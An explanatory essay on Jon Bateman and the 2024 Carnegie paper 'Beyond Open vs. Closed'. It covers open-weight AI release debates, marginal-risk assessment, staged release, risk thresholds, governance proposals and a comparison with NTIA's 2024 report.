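# Jon Bateman on Open-Weight AI Models and Release Decisions

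## Bateman and the dispute over open models, 2022 to spring 2024

Jon Bateman co-directs the Technology and International Affairs Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In July 2024 he and 17 co-signers published *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether companies that build powerful AI models should let anyone download them. The question had split AI policy for more than a year. They argued that the two sides had moved closer together, and listed seven points on which they thought agreement was forming. The paper is still the main public source for Bateman's views on the question, although he didn't write it alone.

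### What people download

When people download an AI model, they get a file of numbers called weights. The model uses these numbers in a very long chain of arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on huge amounts of text and adjusting each number slightly, over and over, until the output improves. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code, but they determine how the model behaves. Although training is very expensive, copying the finished weights costs very little.

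The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send their questions to the developer through a website, an app or a programming interface. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission to a US Commerce Department agency, writes that this arrangement lets the developer filter harmful requests, restrict the answers, watch for misuse and cut a user off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask and can't take the model away. They can also study how its inner workings produce its behavior, and they can alter it, mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but Withers points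 out that this kind of training has largely failed to remove the underlying capability. Someone who holds the weights can reverse the training at low cost.

The largest models are too big to run or fine-tune on consumer hardware, so not everyone who can download them can use them.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because people copy the files. If a researcher discovers a year after release that a closed model can help with something dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer can delete the original and post a warning, but the copies people have already made will keep working.

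### Bateman's career and the 2022 book

Bateman worked in defense before he took up the issue of open models. According to his Carnegie Endowment biography page, *Jon Bateman*, he led teams at the Defense Intelligence Agency that assessed Iran's senior leaders, internal stability and cyber activities. He then developed policies and organizations for military cyber operations in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Just before joining Carnegie, he was a speechwriter for General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the lead analyst in the chairman's internal think tank. At Carnegie he has written about cyber insurance, Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine and how to counter disinformation. A later version of the page also lists a podcast and a teaching job at Georgetown University.

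In his major solo work, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) considers when the US government should restrict technology ties with China through measures such as export controls, visa bans and blocked investments. He sorts the American debate into restrictionists, who think those ties mostly help Beijing, cooperationists, who think they mostly help America, and centrists, among whom he counts himself. He thinks restrictions work fast and can slow a rival for a while, but can also deprive American firms of revenue and talent, deter people from harmless work, or fail. So he would use them to gain time while slower investments in research and education pay off, and only where China "seems close to securing unique, strategically significant, and long-lasting advantages." For restrictions with an economic purpose, he suggests checking how valuable the technology is, whether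 a market leader could lock in its position, and whether the chance to compete will close within five to ten years. Equipment for 5G phone networks passes this test because countries were all buying at once and would keep what they bought for many years, while smartphones fail because their market share shifts gradually.

Bateman thought that most leads in AI would be hard to defend. Know-how spreads through open academic research, and algorithms and training data are easy to steal or copy, so attempts to control AI research or software "would often be ineffectual." His AI case study concerns competition with China and never takes up the release of weights, so it isn't an argument for publishing them. A company could still be unwise to give away a technology that a government can't stop from spreading. In the book, Bateman also treats "AI" as far too broad a category for military restrictions,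 and he thinks anyone who wants partial restrictions should explain where the line falls.

### The two camps

The dispute over releasing model weights was well under way by 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes members of Congress asking Meta's executives to explain why the company had released the weights of its language model, LLaMA, which the members considered dangerous. In Brussels, negotiators were arguing over whether the EU's AI Act should exempt open foundation models (foundation models are large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks).

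President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 called for a public consultation and a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and issued its final report that July. (The 2024 paper attributes the request for comment to NIST, a different agency in the same department.) In NTIA's announcement, its head, Alan Davidson, said that open-weight models make powerful tools accessible, "but that same accessibility also poses serious risks."

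Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, argued for openness. They warned that if everyone else has to rent from the few companies that own the leading closed models, the concentration of power in the last technology era will carry over into the next. They argued that open models would let smaller firms, universities and community groups build their own systems, and would let outsiders check what a model does. They also pointed to the success of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They cited an analysis of 1,067 commercial codebases that found open-source code in 96% of them, and quoted the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who in 1999 compared open-source software to basic science, where each generation passes its progress on to the next.

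Trivedi and Meysenburg's most important argument concerned marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and information. If a search engine already turns up dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They wanted critics to name measurable harms, and warned that "safety," used loosely, could become a bogeyman.

The marginal-risk argument is good, but the software analogy is weaker, as Withers explains. When a program's code is public, more people can find and fix its bugs. With a powerful AI model, much of the worry is that someone will misuse a model that works perfectly well. Having more people inspect the model doesn't help with that, particularly when they are looking at billions of unlabeled numbers.

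Withers, who works at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, made the more cautious case. He pointed out that users can strip out the safeguards, and that the developer can't take the weights back or monitor what happens on other people's machines. He also argued that publishing weights could help rivals. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to limit its ability to train large models, and publishing the weights of such a model gives China what it would have used the chips to produce. A hostile state might also have data the developer lacked, such as a private stock of software exploits, and could use it to fine-tune a published model into a better hacking tool than the one the developer tested.

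Others worried about more serious harms. *Foundation Model Convening* (Menaster 2024), a summary of a meeting that RAND and Carnegie hosted in November 2023, mentions chemical and biological weapons and disinformation campaigns against elections. The most extreme worry was loss of control, meaning AI systems that act on their own in ways neither their makers nor their users intended. Publishing a model would make that harder to fix, because nobody can switch off copies they can't find. Bateman and colleagues described such scenarios as larger in scale than present-day harms but more speculative, which was a fair description in 2024.

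The case for caution also had weaknesses. A closed model's safeguards help only if the company uses them, and the 2024 signatories observed that monitoring was immature, uneven and opaque, so it was hard to tell how often closed models were safer in practice. Withers also expected that rising costs and growing secrecy might leave open models further behind the best closed ones, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the gap has recently narrowed.

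Withers listed benefits of open weights that any advocate would recognize, including closer research, easier customization and freedom from dependence on one supplier. Trivedi and Meysenburg accepted that open models carry risks, but thought the benefits outweighed them. Much of the remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to ask the developer to show that a release is safe enough if it can never be undone, and to ask the critic to show that the harm is real if a restriction would entrench a handful of companies. In the spring of 2024, neither side had the data to show either.

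### The Bellagio meeting

By then a fair number of people had tired of the two-camp framing. Davidson said in a March 22 speech that the choice between open and closed was not binary, and spoke of a "gradient of openness." Mozilla brought together its own group, and its *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* describes some participants who valued openness for its own sake and others who wanted it as a means to competition, privacy or civil rights. The first point of agreement listed in the 2024 paper, that "pro-open" against "anti-open" was no longer a useful way to describe the debate, was therefore not new. Bateman and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they wanted to write the agreement down with some precision so that people could move on to harder questions.

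Carnegie hosted their meeting in late April 2024 at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. The participants spent several days in structured discussion, which resulted in a document that the attendees co-signed, and Carnegie published it on July 23. It has two parts, the seven points of agreement and a list of seventeen open questions. These are the signatories, with the affiliations they gave at the time:

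| Background | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Deep Ganguli (Anthropic), Nicklas Berild Lundblad (Google DeepMind), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), Polina Zvyagina (Meta) |
| Universities | Peter Henderson (Princeton), Larry Lessig (Harvard), Janet Napolitano (University of California, Berkeley), Helen Toner (Georgetown) |
| Non-profits and think tanks | Stephanie A. Bell (Partnership on AI), Brodi Kotila (RAND), Deborah Raji (Mozilla Foundation, also Berkeley), Elizabeth Seger (Demos), Aviya Skowron (EleutherAI) |
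| Carnegie | Jon Bateman, Dan Baer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Matt Sheehan |
| Independent | Glenn O. Brown (consultant, Creative Commons board member) |

The signatories were a varied group. Meta was the best-known American publisher of weights, and Hugging Face runs the site where developers typically post open models, while Anthropic kept its models closed. Lessig, whose essay advocates of openness were quoting in March, signed the same text as Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security.

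The list also has gaps. Nobody from OpenAI signed, though the acknowledgments thank Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, for input. No signatory held a government post at the time, and none came from a Chinese developer. The absence of Chinese developers seems more significant now that Chinese labs are, in Stanford HAI's words, "closing the capability gap." Agreement among these 18 people is decent evidence that the American and British policy world had calmed down, but much weaker evidence about everyone else who could publish a model.

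### Whose views the paper gives

The signatories wrote that the paper "can only speak for its authors" and that its seven points do not commit them or their organizations to act. Zvyagina's signature therefore doesn't bind Meta, and Ganguli's doesn't bind Anthropic. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy.

The 2024 paper shows what Bateman was willing to sign, which may differ from what he would have written alone. His name comes first, ahead of Baer's, although the other seventeen are in alphabetical order, so he probably led the work. But leading it meant looking for wording that people from Meta and Anthropic could both accept, and nobody outside the group can tell from the text who drafted which passage or what anyone gave up. On his own, he might have made a given point more strongly, in either direction, or left it out. The paper's omissions are even less informative,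 since he may hold a view that he couldn't get the others to share. Anything more definite about his opinions has to come from what he has said under his own name.

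## July 2024: degrees of openness and how to judge a release

Bateman and colleagues start from the claim that open and closed models are both here to stay. As far as anyone knew in mid-2024, most published models had done more good than harm, so the signatories accept a wide range of release strategies and let developers choose among them, within broad limits set by the public interest. They make an exception for "a select subset" of models, mostly future ones, whose dangers could outpace the available safeguards and benefits. On this view, people need to decide which models belong in the exception rather than whether open models in general are a good thing.

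That's a sensible way to set up the problem, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. The signatories think a few existing models might already belong in the subset, but they don't name any or say which capabilities would put a model there. People could sign this whether they think one model in a thousand is too dangerous to publish or that nearly every leading model soon will be. In his 2022 book on China, Bateman wanted anyone who proposes a partial restriction to explain where the line falls. The joint paper doesn't do that, perhaps because people from rival companies could never have agreed on a line.

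### What "open" can mean

Openness has several parts. A developer can publish or withhold the weights, code, training data and documentation, and can attach a strict or generous license. It can make these decisions in private, or consult outsiders and explain its reasons. Openness also depends on whether people have the computers, training and language skills to use what they download.

The signatories contrast two examples. One is an open-weight model with a highly permissive license, poor documentation and little ability outside English. The other is a closed model from a transparently run non-profit that gives free support to users in low-income countries. A rural clinic in Kenya might well get more from the closed model, so open weights aren't all that matters. But the clinic would depend on the non-profit's continued goodwill, whereas nobody could take away an open-weight model it had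 downloaded. The examples therefore don't show that good service can replace open weights.

The idea of degrees of release is older than the Carnegie paper. Solaiman, who later signed that paper, sorted the systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
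| Staged | More access as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat window | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | A way to build the model into other software | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

With each step down the table, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer can control less. Staged release doesn't fit the scale well because it is a schedule rather than an amount of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. A single scale also can't show that a developer publishes its weights but withholds its data. Bateman and colleagues therefore treat each component separately, with its own range of options.

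Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Beyond Release*, which distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can actually use it. Access depends on resources (computers and money), technical usability (interfaces and skills), and utility, such as whether the model works well in the user's language. Even a released model can be expensive to run. By their figures, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of chips, or about $300,000 worth at the model's original numerical precision, plus servers. DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, required about $256,000 worth of chips.

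Most people would instead pay a company to host the model, which makes the gap between open and closed models quite small. In early 2025, a million tokens (fragments of words) of input cost $5 for Llama and $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. Meta listed eight languages for its model and Anthropic listed thirteen, including Japanese. The closed model was therefore better for someone who just wanted to ask questions in Japanese, though studying the weights still required an open one.

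Easier access also helps people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues mention apps that put a simple interface on an image model, so people with no technical skill can make fake nude pictures. By contrast, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest open models to confine much of their misuse to well-resourced groups. That is some comfort, but cost is a weak safeguard because published weights stay in circulation while chips get cheaper and engineers find ways to shrink models.

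Many people call all of these models "open source," and the signatories want them to stop. Under definitions that programmers developed over many years, open-source software needs a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for nearly any purpose, including profit. Many open models have narrower terms. Solaiman and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen2 family, which has permissive licenses for its smaller models and more restrictive ones for the larger. Also, nobody can yet analyze weights as fully as code, and a full model release can involve publishing huge amounts of training data, which a software release rarely does.

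The signatories accept that open-source software and open AI models are related. Developers build both open and closed models with open-source tools such as PyTorch, and advocates defend open software and open models with the same values. The label still matters because the EU's AI Act uses only parts of the software definition, so careless use of "open source" can make it unclear which models a legal exemption covers.

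### Why publishing weights raises the stakes

Bateman and colleagues hold that publishing a model's weights tends to amplify both the good and the harm it can do, "though not always symmetrically." They reason that this gives anyone with enough skill and equipment a broad and permanent ability to use, alter and learn from the model. Earlier in 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had broken this down into five properties in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*: broader access, deeper customization, local use, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor it. Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron co-wrote that paper and also signed the Carnegie paper.

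Often the same property produces both the benefit and the harm. Running the model locally lets a hospital keep patient records in its own building, but it also lets a blackmailer work without anyone seeing the requests. Fine-tuning lets a small team adapt the model to a language that big companies neglect, or remove its refusals.

Individual models can be exceptions to this tendency. A closed model that customers can alter heavily and nobody monitors loses much of its safety advantage, and an open model that costs too much to run won't spread its benefits widely. The signatories conclude that such choices about design and operation deserve far more scrutiny, and that the question of weights shouldn't draw attention away from them. This seems right, but a company that monitors its closed model badly can start doing it properly next month, whereas there is no comparable remedy if it regrets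 publishing weights.

### Precautionary friction

For models with especially advanced or harmful capabilities, the signatories recommend "precautionary friction," their term for staged release, structured access and similar steps. They say frontier models should "in many cases" go through these steps before anyone publishes their weights. The purpose is to learn more about a model while the developer can still change course.

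In a staged release, the developer might first limit the model to its own staff and hired testers, then admit a small group of outsiders, and then offer a hosted version to the public and watch for abuse. It would publish the weights only if the earlier stages had turned up nothing too alarming. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months, and studied the possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. A staged release works only if the developer can keep the weights secure. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

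Under structured access, a developer gives each outsider the access their task requires. The developer checks who is asking, records the use and cuts off access if something goes wrong. Someone measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers may need only a programming interface, while research into a model's inner workings often requires the weights. This can serve researchers and auditors quite well, but it does much less for a company that wants to build a product without depending on the developer. The developer also chooses its own examiners, and Solaiman warned in 2023 that such gatekeeping adds to the concentration of power.

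Another limit of friction is that a developer hosting a model learns what people do with its safeguards in place, but little about what they would do after removing them. The developer can partly make up for this by paying testers to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, but the signatories don't specifically ask for that. They also don't say how long a stage should last or what discovery should stop the process. Solaiman found no standard period either, and thought that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. If a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime, the delay will have given little protection.

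### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

To decide whether a particular model should go out, the signatories want developers to assess marginal risks and marginal benefits. In both cases this means subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline*

*marginal benefit = benefit with the release − benefit at the baseline*

The baseline is the situation used for comparison, such as a world where people have search engines but not the new model. Engineers in transport and nuclear energy already make such comparisons. In the debate over open models, Kapoor and colleagues contributed most to this idea by turning it into a six-step procedure. The analyst identifies a specific threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defenses, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend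 itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the procedure to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because open image models had made such pictures far easier to produce, the pictures had already harmed people, and good defenses were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had added to the danger, though that didn't make the studies wrong.

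The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents finding previously unknown flaws. Both a marginal-risk assessment and the baseline it uses can become outdated.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Suppose researchers give three groups of 100 people a safe simulation of a harmful task. Five people complete it with the new open model, four with the best existing open models, and one with only a search engine.

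| Baseline | Calculation | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing open models | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| Search engine | 5 − 1 | 4 |

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The answer of 1 is what this release adds, since 4 people in 100 could still do the damage with models they already have if the developer held this one back. The answer of 4 is what all open models have added, including this one. A developer that wants to publish will be tempted to report the 1, and a critic the 4. Bateman and colleagues mention search results as one possible baseline among others and leave the choice to further research.

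Choosing a baseline gets harder in practice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether the baseline should include AI at all, and if so, whether it should include the developer's own earlier models or only its competitors'. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing an open release with a hosted release of the same kind of model, so that the analyst has to check how well the hosted model's safeguards work rather than assume they do.

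Groups of 100 are also too small to tell these numbers apart. A difference of one success means almost nothing, and even the difference between 5 and 1 could easily be luck. Researchers would need much larger groups, and they'd still have to estimate how many people would attempt the task in real life and how much harm each success would do.

A developer should measure a model's risks and benefits against the same baseline, whichever one it picks. It would be cheating to measure the benefits against a search engine, where they look large, and the risks against rival models, where they look small. The signatories don't state this rule, but it follows from their general demand that developers apply their standards consistently.

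### Where the method runs into trouble

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The signatories had correctly judged where the debate was heading on this point, but the method still has some serious weaknesses.

Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose, in the invented example, that nine more open models follow and each lets one more person in 100 succeed than the model before it. Then 14 people in 100 can complete the task, compared with 1 in 100 using a search engine, although no release added more than 1. Each developer could truthfully report a tiny marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release only with earlier ones "a slippery slope."

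Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined AI companies' safety policies and found that at least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, referred openly or by implication to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the policies let a company relax its own protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The argument is that strict protections on one model achieve little when people can turn to another. Williams and colleagues respond that an airline couldn't persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also point out that a company often can't tell how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it, and that a second unprotected model can reach new users or be combined with the first to do things neither could do alone.

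Bateman and colleagues made most of the points behind this objection in 2024 but didn't connect them. They wrote that evaluators should look at the whole environment, including other models and the people who use them, and called this extremely difficult but necessary. They predicted that as open models multiplied, each new release might matter less and the ecosystem's gradual evolution might matter more. They also warned of "boiling frog" changes, which build up too slowly for decision-makers to notice and respond easily. Their example, though, was people gradually losing control over their own lives and societies to AI agents. They never applied the warning to their own method, which was a real omission because a baseline that moves up with every release makes gradual increases in risk hard to notice.

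An obvious fix is to report marginal risk twice, once against the models already available and once against a fixed baseline such as 2023 technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear which kind of baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both figures would show the risk accumulating but wouldn't stop it. The developer of the tenth model could still correctly argue that withholding only that model would change very little.

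Another problem is that a developer can't recall published weights. A danger that nobody thought to test for can therefore last far longer than it would if the developer hosted the model, yet a test on release day gives the same score in both cases. An analyst could in principle include all the later harm in the estimate, but would have to guess what people will do with the model using tools that don't exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure can't account for risks that nobody has thought of.

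There is a good case for demanding a wider margin of safety when a release can't be undone, even if its average risk looks acceptable. For roughly this reason, Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, want more conservative warning thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* goes further and proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows they can effectively mitigate its risks. Bateman and colleagues don't go that far. They note that publishing weights can have irrevocable effects, and they offer friction as the response. They also mention the precautionary principle, the idea of acting against possible great harms before the science is settled, but they present it as a rule decision-makers might fall back on and don't adopt it themselves.

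Delaying a release can also do harm. If a useful medical tool comes out a year late, it can be too late for some of the people who needed it. But a developer can usually end a delay whenever it likes, and it can't undo a release. That is a good reason to be cautious with the most capable models, but not to hold back a small model that does nothing new.

The benefits are the least developed part of the method. The signatories name marginal benefits alongside marginal risks but explain them in a single sentence, saying that a similar assessment "can also help." They later concede that the evidence on some of the special benefits of open release, such as letting low-income countries take part in AI innovation, is still anecdotal. Researchers could conceivably count how many testers complete a harmful task, but it's much harder to count the companies that nobody would have founded without an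 open model, or to measure a country's independence from foreign suppliers.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to trade marginal benefits against marginal risks, and that it leaves out what is lost when a model isn't released. Solaiman's later work on access suggests starting with who can afford to run a model, who can adapt it, and whether it works in their language. These can be measured, but they don't combine into a single quantity to weigh against the chance of a disaster.

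## July 2024: what companies and governments should do

In the sixth of their seven points, Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that no calculation can settle whether a release is worth its risks, so somebody has to make a judgment. They write that whoever decides will have imperfect information, and that the decision will depend on how much risk and uncertainty that person is willing to accept. Two careful people could reason correctly from the same test results and still disagree about whether to publish the weights.

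CSET, the Georgetown research center where Toner works, had similarly argued earlier in the debate that when the evidence is unclear, people lean on whichever issue they already care about most, such as innovation or national security. But people who all put safety first also disagree about open weights, largely because they disagree about facts, and better research could settle some of those disagreements. So although risk tolerance is a value judgment, not every dispute about open models is about values.

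### Standards for whoever decides

The signatories ask for decisions that are well reasoned, consistent and openly explained, and that consider more than profit or self-interest. In 2024 a fairly small number of for-profit companies, mostly Western, made most of the decisions about highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Privacy and consumer-protection rules had some influence, as did companies' worries about lawsuits and future regulation.

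Under these standards, a company couldn't call one model too dangerous to publish and then publish a similar one six months later without explanation, which would be an improvement. But the standards cover only procedure, and a company could meet all of them and still release something terrible. For example, it could announce that it will accept a 1% chance of a major disaster for the sake of scientific progress, give its reasons at length, and apply the same rule to every model, even though most of the people who would suffer in the disaster never agreed to that risk. The signatories do want companies to consider society's interests and views, but companies would still decide how to weigh them.

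Even if each company is consistent in its own decisions, companies will still differ from one another. According to *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish a model with minimal evaluation even though another considers it too dangerous to release. If ten companies can build such a model, the one most willing to take risks effectively decides for everyone whether it is released.

### Testing by governments

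The signatories see a good case for governments to test models for national security risks, because governments have data and skills that companies lack. If the relevant facts are classified, a company can't easily tell whether its model's advice on building a weapon would work. This kind of testing is also more politically feasible than most, and somewhat less likely to become partisan.

They then list many ways these tests could go wrong. Nobody has clearly defined their scope, so an agency could examine too little or too much, or gradually take on jobs that nobody gave it. Secrecy shuts out people with a stake in the results and makes the methods hard to trust, although a government can declassify findings or give clearances to chosen experts. An agency could end up serving the industry it is supposed to examine. Very few governments have the capacity to do useful tests, and those that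 could build it may not keep paying for it. Politicians may also distort or misunderstand the results. The signatories therefore want governments to treat the new national AI safety institutes as experiments, adjust them as needed, and eventually review the whole effort.

Even a perfect test can prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share certain results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. But the signatories observe that the order didn't specify whether or how the results would inform any particular decision. If an official had learned that a company was about to publish a model that gave excellent advice on nerve agents, the order would have provided no guidance on what to do.

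### Thresholds and incomplete evidence

Risk thresholds could connect tests to decisions. A threshold is a level of danger or capability, chosen in advance, at which the developer has to take some further step. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish thresholds and plans for reducing the risks. The signatories thought the earliest versions had already helped by raising the status of safety testing inside the companies and giving the British and South Korean governments something concrete to negotiate from.

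But the signatories also had doubts about the thresholds, which were so abstract that outsiders couldn't tell how a company would interpret them. Companies also hadn't fully explained who would enforce the thresholds when a lot of money was at stake. It was also unclear what form thresholds should take. Numbers, such as the amount of computing used in training, are easy to check but can miss what matters, while phrases such as "paradigm-shifting" make it easy for a company to decide that its own model doesn't qualify. The signatories suggested trying combinations of the two and learning from insurers and financial regulators, who have long had to define and predict serious harms.

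Some people hope better tests will show how close a model is to a danger zone, but others expect people to keep arguing about where that zone lies. Bateman and colleagues also warn that people with an interest in delay could exploit gaps in the evidence. This tactic has been a major obstacle to regulating tobacco, toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases. They want people to ask how much information each decision needs, and to design ways of making decisions that can work without the rest.

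This is sensible, but the signatories don't set a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. Somebody needs to, because a legislator could use this to justify restricting a model before anyone has proved it dangerous, and a company could use it to justify publishing one before anyone has proved it safe.

### Sharing the job

Industry knows the technology and moves quickly, but it has narrow interests and faces competition. Government has a public mission, but it is often slow and clumsy, and special interests can capture it. The signatories suggest exploring arrangements that combine the strengths of both. They give each idea only a sentence or two, so readers have to infer most of its effect on a release decision.

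Companies and civil society groups could set up independent foundations to make certain decisions, including what standard a model must meet before release. A company would then check its model against a standard it hadn't written alone, which would help with conflicts of interest as long as the companies didn't control the foundation's budget. But a developer could ignore the standard by never joining, or might join and then leave when the standard became inconvenient.

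Governments could encourage or require companies to buy large amounts of insurance, which would turn the insurer into a kind of regulator. Suppose an insurer thinks a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage that the company would have to pay for. The expected loss is $10 million, so the insurer would charge at least that much. It would lower the price if the company reduced the risk by running more tests or keeping the weights private, so the company would have a financial reason to be careful before anything went wrong. However, this works only if courts would make the company pay for what strangers do with its model. Insurers also have very few past losses to base their estimates on, and no insurer could cover the worst outcomes.

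Litigation funds would pay for lawsuits against people who misuse a model in breach of its license. That could make license terms easier to enforce and developers more comfortable releasing model weights. The funds would work best against companies that can be found and made to pay damages. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the license prohibited it, and a better-funded lawsuit probably wouldn't have prevented that.

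Protected whistleblower channels would let an employee reveal that a company had skipped its tests or hidden a bad result. Timing matters a great deal with open weights, since a warning could change the release decision only if it came before release. The employee also needs to reach someone with the power to act.

The signatories also suggest drafting model federal laws in advance. Congress rarely passes major legislation, but a court ruling or an AI catastrophe could abruptly change that. A draft has no legal effect on releases until Congress enacts it, but legislators in a hurry after a disaster would do better with a text that people had already debated for years.

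### Defenses outside the model, and other countries

Society can also protect itself by strengthening what attackers would target. The signatories mention investment in biodefense and cybersecurity, and exercises in which decision-makers rehearse an emergency. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer from hackers whether they use an open model, a closed model or none. Such defenses are especially valuable once weights are public, and they work against foreign models that domestic law can't reach. They don't help with some harms, such as a student making fake nude pictures of a classmate.

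The signatories describe a range of possible international arrangements, from a large system of institutions comparable to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to more of the present mixture of scientific exchanges and small projects among friendly states. In between, they think the major powers could conceivably agree on a small but powerful set of rules aimed only at loss of control, perhaps helped by controls built into chips. A narrow agreement is easier to imagine because no government wants to lose control of its own AI, whereas governments disagree deeply about fairness and misinformation, which the signatories think may belong in domestic law. But such narrow rules would not address most ordinary misuse of open models.

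### Who could stop a release

Bateman and colleagues don't propose a ban, a licensing requirement or a capability threshold, and they don't name a body with the power to stop a release. They mention licensing once, in a list of possible mechanisms alongside standards and reporting. They want the public to have a substantial role in governance, but they rule out "public vetoes of private decisionmaking." That phrase is about public participation, so it doesn't exclude a regulator with a veto.

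None of this shows that Bateman opposes such powers, and in his 2022 book he was willing to use government restrictions on technology.

A critic could reasonably object that they agreed only by leaving out the hardest question, which is which models would be too dangerous to publish and who would stop their release. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), an earlier paper on AI policy, helps explain the worry. It borrows from legal scholars the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people settle a practical matter without settling their deeper disagreements, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such agreements can be very useful when the matter is urgent and the deeper dispute looks intractable, but they need to reach concrete policies. People who agree only on broad principles may interpret them in incompatible ways, leaving both the dispute and the practical matter unsettled.

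A dispute in California soon gave the objection some support. On August 7, 2024, fifteen days after the paper came out, Lessig and three computer scientists backed SB 1047, a state bill on safety testing for the most expensive AI models. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" and argued that society can't simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments. The next day, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told the bill's sponsor that they supported responsible development but feared the bill as written would harm the open-source community. Raji, Skowron and Solaiman were affiliated with those organizations, although an organization's letter doesn't show what each of them thought.

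The bill was fairly mild. It didn't create a licensing system or require companies to get government permission before releasing a model, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even so, it divided people and organizations whose views had seemed close in July.

The signatories can reply that they never claimed to have settled this. They write that their seven points "leave much unresolved," and they ask who should take part in release decisions and what power those people should have. They offered the points as a starting place, and it's hard to argue usefully about who should regulate the most dangerous open models with people who think the only issue is whether openness is good or bad.

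That answers the charge that they hid their disagreement. It does less to show that the agreement is useful, because even if they leave open the question of who decides, in practice the company decides as long as nobody else has the power to stop a release.

### NTIA's report a week later

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's study, came out on July 30 and drew on 332 public comments. NTIA advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them at that time. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

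This is close to the Carnegie position. Both groups judge a release by marginal risk, see large benefits in open models, and allow that some future models may need tighter control. NTIA is more definite about what the government should do:

| Question | Bateman and colleagues | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government restrict open weights now? | No direct answer, though a wide range of release strategies is acceptable | No |
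| What would justify restrictions later? | Risks that could outpace safeguards and benefits | Marginal risks that substantially outweigh marginal benefits |
| Who would act? | An open question | The federal government |
| What could it do? | Study many mechanisms, including licensing | Require licenses, allow only hosted access, or block release entirely |

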